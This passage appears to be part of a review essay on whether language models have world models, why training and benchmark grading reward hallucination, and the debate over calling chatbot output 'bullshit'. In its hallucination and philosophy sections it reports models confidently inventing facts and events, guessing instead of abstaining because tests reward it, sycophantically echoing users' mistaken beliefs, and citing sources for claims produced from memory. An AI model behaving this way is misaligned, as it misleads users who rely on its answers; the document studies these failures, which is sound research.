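| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with changed street lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | nearly 100% |

The tests on longer continuations suggest that none of the three networks had a coherent map, even though all three were excellent by ordinary standards. Between 96 and 99 percent of their routes between new pairs of places were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

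Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a map from the routes produced by the random-walk network. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, but the map still contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then drew a second map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan. So the network's errors were not just random deviations from an accurate map.

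The flaws mattered when routes included detours. When each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a different legal turn, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes about two thirds of the time, down from 99 percent without detours. At a 10 percent chance, it produced them less than a tenth of the time. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes more than 90 percent of the time when half the turns were detours.

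This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on probes, because the networks contained information that they did not use as a map. A probe could read the current intersection from the networks' activations more than nine times out of ten, but the networks could not reliably work out where to go from there.

However, the test of whether two routes to the same place allow the same continuations is very strict. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives each turn a probability above 1 percent, so a turn at 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after the other counts as a contradiction. Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds and rules. It also seems unfair to expect a network trained only on shortest routes to give much probability to legal turns in the wrong direction, since it has hardly ever seen any. The network trained on random walks is a fairer case and did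 much better, though it still failed the same-place test half the time.

Some of the incoherence may also be due to the networks' design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48 layers instead of 12 and reports substantial gains from the added depth. It also changed the test routes to require no longer planning than the training routes, because a network with a sound map may still fail at planning. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the taxi test on networks trained to predict several tokens ahead, on the grounds that the test exposes broken routes that a test of single steps would miss.

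The original study found a similar contrast in Othello. The Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the tests on continuations and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The version trained on championship games failed both tests, even though a probe could recover much of the board from it. The claim that Othello-GPT has a model of the board is therefore much better supported for the network trained on random games.

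Vafa and colleagues also gave chatbots puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated them consistently only 21 percent of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the test shows how a model can give the right answer without keeping track of the possibilities.

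### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network carries over from prediction to a new task. The paper illustrates the question with Johannes Kepler, who could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton, who found a law that explained those orbits and also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

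They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that had already found something like this law should need only a few examples. After training on 1 percent of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended on nothing except the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass. The software did find Newton's law when it worked from a predictor with access to the true state of each system.

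A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the training data may have contained hardly any information about m₁. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The resulting formula was still wrong, although the force now decreased with distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to choices in the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, whose vector was initially random. The network therefore had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours, and a linear probe showed that it had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave new networks exact coordinates and added small random errors to the inputs during training, which made the networks less sensitive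 to their own errors.

What these networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Newton's law requires only the current and previous positions to calculate the next one, so Liu and colleagues describe the two-position network as Newtonian and the 100-position network as Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions.

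A network that hasn't learned Newton's law may therefore still have learned something about the world. The shape of an orbit is also a fact about the world, and it was more useful for this task. But the reply is not conclusive, because it uses simpler simulations than the original study and relies on linear probes. It also shows that a fairly high probe score proves little, since a probe could recover the force with an R² of 0.9 from a network that supposedly worked by fitting ellipses.

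Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to other sequences of moves that led to the same board. A network of the same type as Othello-GPT did no better after training on Othello than when it started from random weights, although four other types of network did improve. Arbitrary labels are a strange test, because a network that tracks individual discs would not be expected to treat similar boards as unrelated. But networks that scored better on this test also tended to be better at learning more natural tasks, such as judging which player had more discs.

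When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves. The internal board state might therefore track only as much of the position as the next move requires. Whether it represents the board or only the legal moves is much like the question of whether a frog's cells represent flies or food. Editing experiments show that the discs matter to the network's predictions, but training never rewarded the network for correctly representing a disc that didn't affect the legal moves.

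### Whether text and images lead to the same structure

If networks trained on text and networks trained on images develop the same internal structure despite their very different inputs, one possible explanation is that both reflect the world. Huh and colleagues (2024) defend this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow.

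*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* sets out the reasoning. Suppose the world consists of events, and that text and photographs both record them. Some events occur together more often than chance would predict, which the following quantity measures:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If two events occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4. Some training methods push the dot product of the pair's vectors towards this number. If events match their records one to one in both text and images, the PMIs are the same in both media. With unlimited data and capacity, a text network and an image network would then learn the same geometry, though one might be rotated relative to the other.

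The assumption about records is very unrealistic, since much text does not describe any event. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that networks share structure but rejects the conclusion that this structure captures the fundamental nature of reality. In both English and Portuguese, the word for a dragon has a vector close to those for a serpent and a monster, and pictures of dragons are similarly close to pictures of serpents, even though there are no dragons to explain the agreement. The paper also distinguishes agreement between networks from accuracy. Two networks could agree because the people who wrote the text and the people who took the photographs share the same interests or mistakes.

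The strength of the evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. One method tabulates how similar each network's representations of every pair of items are, then correlates the two networks' tables. "Cat" should be closer to "kitten" than to "truck" in both. But the correlation can be positive and still tiny. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* counts as support a comparison between word vectors and electrical activity in the brain in which the average correlations were about 0.06 and 0.09.

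Another method trains a mapping from one network's vectors to the other's. This has the same weakness as a probe, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can create the agreement it is supposed to detect. Agreement found with a simple rotation is more convincing, but in high-dimensional spaces some vectors are close to many others by chance, and researchers have to correct for these before they count matches.

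Matching without any paired examples is a stricter test. In one study the paper describes, a method given no labeled images used the similarity tables to match images with words for ten categories. It was right 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. That is impressive, but it is far from showing that the tables have the same structure.

Another study is closer to the case of Harnad's dictionary reader, who needs a small starting vocabulary. A program received a few words with their matching images, then had to pair two new words with two new images by comparing their similarities to the ones it knew. It was right about 80 percent of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90 percent of the time with 83, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The study used the same kind of algorithm to produce the vectors for both words and images, which may account for some of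 the agreement. The results suggest that a few links between words and pictures can help to establish others, but not that a language model trained only on text makes any such link itself.

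## Why training favours plausible statements, and how far it favours true ones

Researchers can sometimes read a town's location, or the truth of a simple statement, from a network's activations. Whether the network also produces true statements depends on what training rewards. Pretraining, the first stage of training, rewards a close match with human text.

### What the pretraining loss rewards

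Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(p̂) = E_{x∼p}[−log p̂(x)]

Here x is a text from the training distribution p, and p̂(x) is the probability that the network assigns to it. The formula averages the negative logarithm of this probability over texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a network minimises the loss by predicting every next token as well as it can. The loss is lowest when p̂ equals p, which means the network produces each text exactly as often as people do. The formula does not depend on whether a text is true. This is one reason people accuse language models of being indifferent to truth, an accusation the next section discusses.

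Suppose 95 percent of texts that begin "The Eiffel Tower was completed in" continue with 1889 and 5 percent with 1887. A network that gives the two dates probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.20 on that token. A network that gives the true date a probability of 0.999 does worse, at about 0.35, because its loss is very high on the few texts with the wrong date. The loss therefore favours the truth only as much as the training text does. For the Eiffel Tower it favours the truth quite strongly, since most people who write the date get it right.

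Some facts, such as country capitals and Einstein's birthday, occur so often that a network can learn them one by one. For spelling and addition, it can learn rules that also cover new cases. The birthday of a private person may occur only once in the training text, if at all, and no rule predicts it. If the network hasn't learned the date, its best prediction is to spread the probability evenly over the whole year. But when the software draws a date from that prediction to finish the sentence, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when he was born.

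*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the conflict between predicting and generating with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a program that writes such sentences from scratch will nearly always describe a meal that never happened.

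### Facts that occur only once

Kalai and Vempala used this conflict to derive a lower bound on how often a pretrained model produces falsehoods. They used Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20 percent. By the same reasoning, if a fifth of the training documents contain a fact that occurs nowhere else in the training data, about a fifth of further documents would contain a fact that is absent from that data.

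Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if statements that it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in human text. Such a model has to give at least about a fifth of its probability to statements it has not seen. It has no way of telling which of these are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

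hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 (F/H) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, M is the number of facts that occur in exactly one of them divided by n, C measures how far the model is from being calibrated, F is the number of facts, and H is the number of possible falsehoods of the same type. Take a million documents, 200,000 facts that occur once, a miscalibration of 0.02, and a million falsehoods for every fact. The bound is then 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 17 percent of what the model generates about such facts will be false.

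The proof simplifies by assuming that each document contains at most one fact and no errors, and that the model generates text without a prompt. Most importantly, it assumes that all statements the training data leave open are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails if the world is predictable, for instance if someone eats the same lunch every day, and Kalai and Vempala expect fewer hallucinations in that case. They also give a weaker bound that allows some statements to be more likely than others.

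The first two assumptions simplify the mathematics, and errors in real training data would probably make hallucination worse. But the assumption that the text is error-free is also the theorem's only connection to the world. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same theory, points out that a "fact" in the theory is any statement that the source of the training text might contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement is true.

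The bound does not reliably predict numbers for real models either. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried treating the bound as an equation and found that the weight of each term varied greatly with the model's type, capacity and data. They rely only on the general relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that occur once.

The bound does not explain invented references, as Kalai and Vempala note. Authors and publishers advertise publications and indexes list them, so a typical title occurs many times in the training data and M should be low. If models invent titles anyway, there must be another cause, perhaps the limited capacity of a network that has to store many other things.

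### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, most of whom worked at OpenAI, proved a more general bound in the 2025 paper. They published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their idea was to compare generating text with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Half of the test consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half consists of errors drawn at random with equal probability. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

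err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err_iiv is its error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").

The factor of 2 arises because the test and the generation error give different weights to the same mistakes. If the model gives a false text a probability above 1/|E|, the test wrongly counts it as valid. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error. The test also wrongly counts valid texts below this threshold as false. If these make up 10 percent of human text, they make up 5 percent of the test. A calibrated model will also generate texts from below the threshold about 10 percent of the time. Few of these can be valid, since there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors, so the generation error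 is again about twice the test error.

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. If the model gave those texts too much or too little probability overall, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, so training would not have reached a minimum. Like the earlier bound, the theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, but it holds for any kind of network and extends to models that answer prompts.

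For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10 percent of the test, it will generate errors at least 20 percent of the time, minus about half a percentage point and δ. This is an improvement on the earlier bound, which is nearly useless for birthdays. With only 364 falsehoods per fact, its third term would be 300/364, or 0.82. For arbitrary facts, the newer paper proves instead that, again with a probability of at least 99 percent,

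err ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples whose question gets an answer only once, and K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, a fifth of them on birthdays that occur once, the rate is at least 18 percent minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated models have an error rate close to s, so there is little room to raise the bound.

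Language models make errors on simple rules as well as on rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though there is only one. The network receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which are badly suited to counting letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Reasoning was a more natural remedy here than more training examples, but it cannot supply a fact such as a stranger's birthday.

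### Models that abstain

A model can escape the bounds by declining to answer, although the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial example, a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The program never errs, but the theorem still holds because δ is large for it. OpenAI's summary of the paper for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, accordingly rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

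This objection is correct, and the paper that proves the theorem also includes it. It limits the result to pretrained models that have not been fine-tuned. It also shows how narrow the theorem's sense of "calibrated" is. A model that abstains counts as miscalibrated because it outputs "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text. It might still judge its own chances of being right very well, which is what people usually mean by calibration.

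Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, because the newer theorem already allows for them. A pretrained model would learn how often people decline to answer, but people decline when they themselves lack the information, whether or not the model has it. Teaching a model to abstain at the right times is therefore left to fine-tuning.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability c of being right earns c points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Guessing therefore never scores lower, and it scores higher on average whenever c is above 0. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but perhaps less than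 for a fair answer containing a factual error.

They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the penalty in the question. A guess then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 80 percent likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 percent it expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain.

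The choice of grading can reverse a ranking. The *Nature* article gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if each error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini by accuracy alone, though it was wrong more than three times as often. When GPT-5-mini was instructed to always guess, with no penalty for errors, it answered nearly everything and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's. Only about 9 percent of its extra answers were right, compared with 43 percent on the questions it had chosen to answer before, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

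In another experiment in the *Nature* article, four models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject the technique. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the same technique raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, stating the penalty made the models more cautious, but without the technique all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

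This is good evidence that grading affects which techniques look worthwhile. It is less direct evidence about why models guess, because the experiment did not compare models trained under different grading schemes. The argument also depends on developers optimising leaderboard scores. They clearly have other aims too, since GPT-5-mini declined 63 percent of the questions. Users also rarely state how serious an error would be, so a model that responds well to stated penalties may still misjudge an ordinary request.

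### What fine-tuning changes

Pretraining gives a model fairly good calibration in the ordinary sense, at least on some tests. Both papers reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, and afterwards the match was worse. Kalai and Vempala regard some loss of calibration as a consequence of reducing falsehoods. However, they note that calibration on four given options differs from the calibration in their theorem, so the GPT-4 results illustrate the theory but don't confirm it.

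Fine-tuning also removes some errors that pretraining copies from people. According to Kalai and colleagues, it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which the pretraining loss rewards because they occur often in the training text. Its effect on rarer facts is less consistent. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the rate of hallucination and then raised it.

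Human ratings can also push a model towards agreeing with its users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Raters who share a user's mistaken belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. If raters do this often and don't check the facts, fine-tuning will reward a model for working out what a user believes and repeating it. Penalties for wrong answers would help only if the grader can recognise the user's mistake.

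### Signals for known and unknown names

To abstain at the right times, a network needs some internal signal of what it can recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. For several kinds of entity, including athletes and films, they found directions in the activations that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't.

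The researchers found these directions in a pretrained model, yet changing them altered how often the fine-tuned chat model refused to answer. They suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted certain attention heads, the parts of the network that copy information from one token to another. These heads normally move facts about a person from the name to the end of the question, where the network produces its answer.

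The signal concerns the name, but users usually ask about one particular fact. Suppose a historian's name occurs often in the training text but the titles of her articles hardly ever do. If a user asks for one of those titles and the network treats her as known, nothing holds back an answer, and the network may make up a plausible title. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that traced hallucinations to misfires of this kind of recognition. This would explain why a model can decline to discuss an invented person but confidently misdescribe a real one.

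Nguyen and colleagues examined cases where a network has a signal that it should abstain but answers anyway, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. For each question, they took the highest score among first tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among those that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin correctly predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases.

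The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81 percent of the time (chance would be 50). Still, the margin was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of each network's components, typically about 5 percent. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. A small classifier using these components' activations chose correctly between answering and abstaining more often than the models did, by 12.2 percentage points.

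So these models contained information about their own limits that their decisions to answer did not fully reflect. But weak signals can't be the whole explanation, because amplifying the later components' output up to 1,000 times hardly reduced the wrong decisions to answer. The questions also only partly match the birthday problem. Some had no definite answer for anyone, and others came with a passage that lacked the information needed, so a model could recognise many of them as unanswerable without any signal about what it had stored.

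### Answering from memory in 2026

Some benchmarks now score errors and abstentions separately. One of the largest is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It tests recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, which corresponds to t = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. A second figure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined.

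In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on the main score with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, both from Anthropic. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Since its main score was 46, it must have given wrong answers to about 22 percent of the questions, which is roughly 70 percent of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 11 percent. From that and its main score, its accuracy works out at about 59 percent. The same figures show what other penalties would have done, if the models had answered in the same way:

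| Model | Correct | Wrong | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 68 | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 59 | 54 | about 45 |

Carbon is much safer for a user who can't check every answer, because about one in thirteen of its definite answers was wrong, compared with one in four for Fable 5.1. A user who can check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1.

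A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate in October, at 4 percent, but was not among the top three on the main score, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1 percent for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined or only partly answered almost every question it did not get right.

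Models' knowledge and their restraint in answering have not improved together. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28 percent, while the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57 percent. Its main score was only 20, which means it answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly. By September, on the same version of the test, Fable 5.1 had reached 67 percent accuracy and answered about 24 percent of questions wrongly, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest main score, 44. Version 1.1 then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the October results are not comparable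 with the earlier ones.

Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-5.5 mostly because it answered more questions correctly. When it lacked the answer, it still gave a wrong one about 73 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for GPT-5.5. These tests cover only what a model can recall without help. A model can also misreport a document in its context, and a later section covers tests of that.

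## Whether the output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

The pretraining loss does not measure whether a text is true. Partly for this reason, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue that chatbots are bullshitting even when their answers are right. They use the word in the sense Harry Frankfurt gave it in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*.

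### Lying and bullshitting

Suppose a tour guide knows that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 but tells visitors 1887. He is lying, and he has to keep the real date in mind to mislead them about it. Another guide doesn't know the date and says "1889" because a definite answer makes him sound like an expert. On Frankfurt's account he is bullshitting, even though his answer is true.

A liar and a bullshitter both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth. In a passage quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Frankfurt explains that a liar hides his attempt to make us believe something he thinks is false, while a bullshitter hides that he doesn't much care whether his statements are true. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies, because a liar at least pays attention to the truth.

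*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) lists four conditions that summarise Frankfurt's view. The bullshitter does not care whether the statement is true, does not care what the audience believes, intends to hide the bullshitting, and is not lying. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to all four. Even some of Frankfurt's own examples seem to involve no deception. For example, when Fania Pascal told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, she was surely not trying to mislead him about how much she knew about dogs.

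### The argument about ChatGPT

Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), they argue that ChatGPT clearly produces at least the soft kind. Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
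2. Developers designed ChatGPT to produce convincing, human-like text, not to convey truths.
3. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it intends neither to convey the truth nor to hide it.
4. If it does have intentions, they follow its design, so the same holds.
5. A speaker that intends neither to convey the truth nor to hide it is indifferent to it.

Hicks and colleagues conclude that everything ChatGPT outputs is bullshit, including the true statements. They accept that a model will be right more often than chance, because people mostly write true things. But they point out that good bullshit often contains some truth, which helps make it convincing.

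"ChatGPT is bullshit" treats hard bullshit more tentatively, since it requires an intention to mislead people about one's agenda. The paper suggests that a model may have something close to this intention, because its developers shaped it by a process similar to selective breeding. If they selected it for seeming like a normal conversation partner, it misleads people about its agenda by appearing to have one. The intention could also come from the user, such as a student who submits a generated essay and wants the reader to think an attentive person wrote it. Language Log similarly calls chatbots "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy".

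Hicks and colleagues reject the word "hallucination" because a person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, while a language model perceives nothing. Hallucination also departs from normal perception, whereas a model produces a wrong date by the same process as a right one. They also worry that the word lets companies blame the model and suggests that connecting the model to real sources would cure the problem.

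The point about perception seems right, but the claim that nothing unusual happens when a model is wrong is more doubtful. Some researchers have traced false answers to errors in the internal signals that distinguish known names from unknown ones, so in those cases something has gone wrong inside the network.

### Whether indifference requires a mind

Several critics object to premise 5 by denying that a model can be indifferent. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, argues that only an agent can be indifferent to anything, so applying the word to a model is a category mistake, like saying that a mathematical function is indifferent to its output. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* similarly argues that two other academics, Flenady and Sparrow, confuse human intent with the workings of a statistical system. Gunkel and Coghlan (2025),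 writing in the same journal as Hicks and colleagues, object that the label misrepresents language models and that the case for it is too quick.

Hicks and colleagues' paper already contains a reply to the objection about agents. They use "indifferent" to mean only that something doesn't care about the truth. A rock is indifferent in this sense too, but it doesn't produce text that looks like a series of statements. This reply saves the argument but makes its conclusion much weaker. A simple program that looks up dates in a flawless almanac and prints them in sentences would have no intentions, so by premises 3 and 5 it would be indifferent to truth, and its output would be soft bullshit.

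Fisher raises a different problem with the word "speaker" in premise 1. On the usual view, saying something requires an intention, so stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" haven't said anything. If a model has no intentions, it doesn't say anything either, so it isn't a speaker and can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

### Checking an answer before giving it

Fisher still thinks Hicks and colleagues are broadly right to compare models with human bullshitters, so she offers a definition that does not mention minds. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a fact-seeking prompt with a statement it has not assessed for truth. The almanac program plausibly doesn't meet this definition, since its answers depend on a record of the facts. A model writing a story on request doesn't meet it either, because the user isn't asking for facts. But a model that answers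 a factual question by unconstrained next-word prediction is bullshitting, and Fisher regards this as the default.

In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 where Major came out of the pond soaked and smiling. A month later, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of the incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. The example illustrates what such a check might achieve, but it doesn't show that one was in place, because Fisher notes that other users could still get invented accounts from similar prompts.

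Developers could have software compare a finished draft with published text and remove or flag anything doubtful. The software could also recognise a factual question at the outset and pass it to a search engine or to a program that calculates the answer, such as Wolfram|Alpha. In Fisher's view, a system with such checks would not be bullshitting even if the checks failed or the sources were poor. People who repeat what they read in a bad newspaper are mistaken, but they are not bullshitting. Even a system that released only the statements it had assessed as false would not be bullshitting, although it might be doing something similar to lying.

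Hicks and colleagues are more pessimistic about search tools and databases. A model writes its queries the same way it writes the rest of its text, and they think it uses the results only to make its answer more convincing. Fisher's view seems right for a system that copies a retrieved sentence, but less clearly right for the many systems that write their own answers with the retrieved pages in the context. Wallat and colleagues found that a model can cite such a page for a claim it produced from memory. In that case, retrieving the page did not amount to assessing the claim.

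Fisher's definition also doesn't specify where the assessment must happen. If a network's internal activity distinguishes true statements from false ones and affects which ones it produces, the network may be making a rudimentary assessment without any added software. Whether an unaided model bullshits in Fisher's sense is therefore partly an empirical question.

### What a chatbot is for

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, claims that earlier responses, including those of Fisher and of Gunkel and Coghlan, address Hicks and colleagues' argument on its own terms only in part or not at all. His rebuttal concerns premises 1 and 2. In a summary for a general audience, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he points out that people rehearsing a play or singing a song don't care whether the words are true, but aren't bullshitting. He thinks the difference is that a bullshitter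 has an ulterior motive, and that without one the word "bullshit" loses its moral force. The play and the song are good counterexamples to premise 1 as it stands, but Hicks and colleagues could avoid them by limiting their definition to answers to factual questions, as Fisher does.

Routledge argues against premise 2 using philosophical theories of what artefacts are for. Larry Wright's theory says that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas connect an artefact's function with its designers' plan for how people will use it. On either theory, giving true answers could be one of a chatbot's functions, because developers reward correct answers during some kinds of fine-tuning and offer chatbots to the public as a way of getting questions answered.

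Hicks and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they compare a model's training to selective breeding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière use that idea to argue that fine-tuning can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible for a model that has only been pretrained than for a finished chatbot.

Routledge compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the one that makes the sentence true. A model can track the truth indirectly by tracking what people write, and how well it does so depends on its training data and fine-tuning. Just as a compass becomes unreliable near the magnetic poles, a model is least reliable where facts are rare in its training text or where many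 people believe something false.

Some of the dispute concerns the effects of the word "bullshit" rather than its accuracy. Hicks hoped it would put students off using chatbots, according to Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics*. Routledge argues that the word is counterproductive because it supports people who want to ban chatbots or design assessments to keep them out. He thinks universities would do better to teach students how to question the output. He cites a 2025 survey in which 88 percent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53 percent a year earlier. In a study at the University of Reading, 94 percent of AI-generated coursework went undetected. These figures suggest that bans are hard to enforce, but they do not show whether calling the output bullshit affects how wisely students use it.

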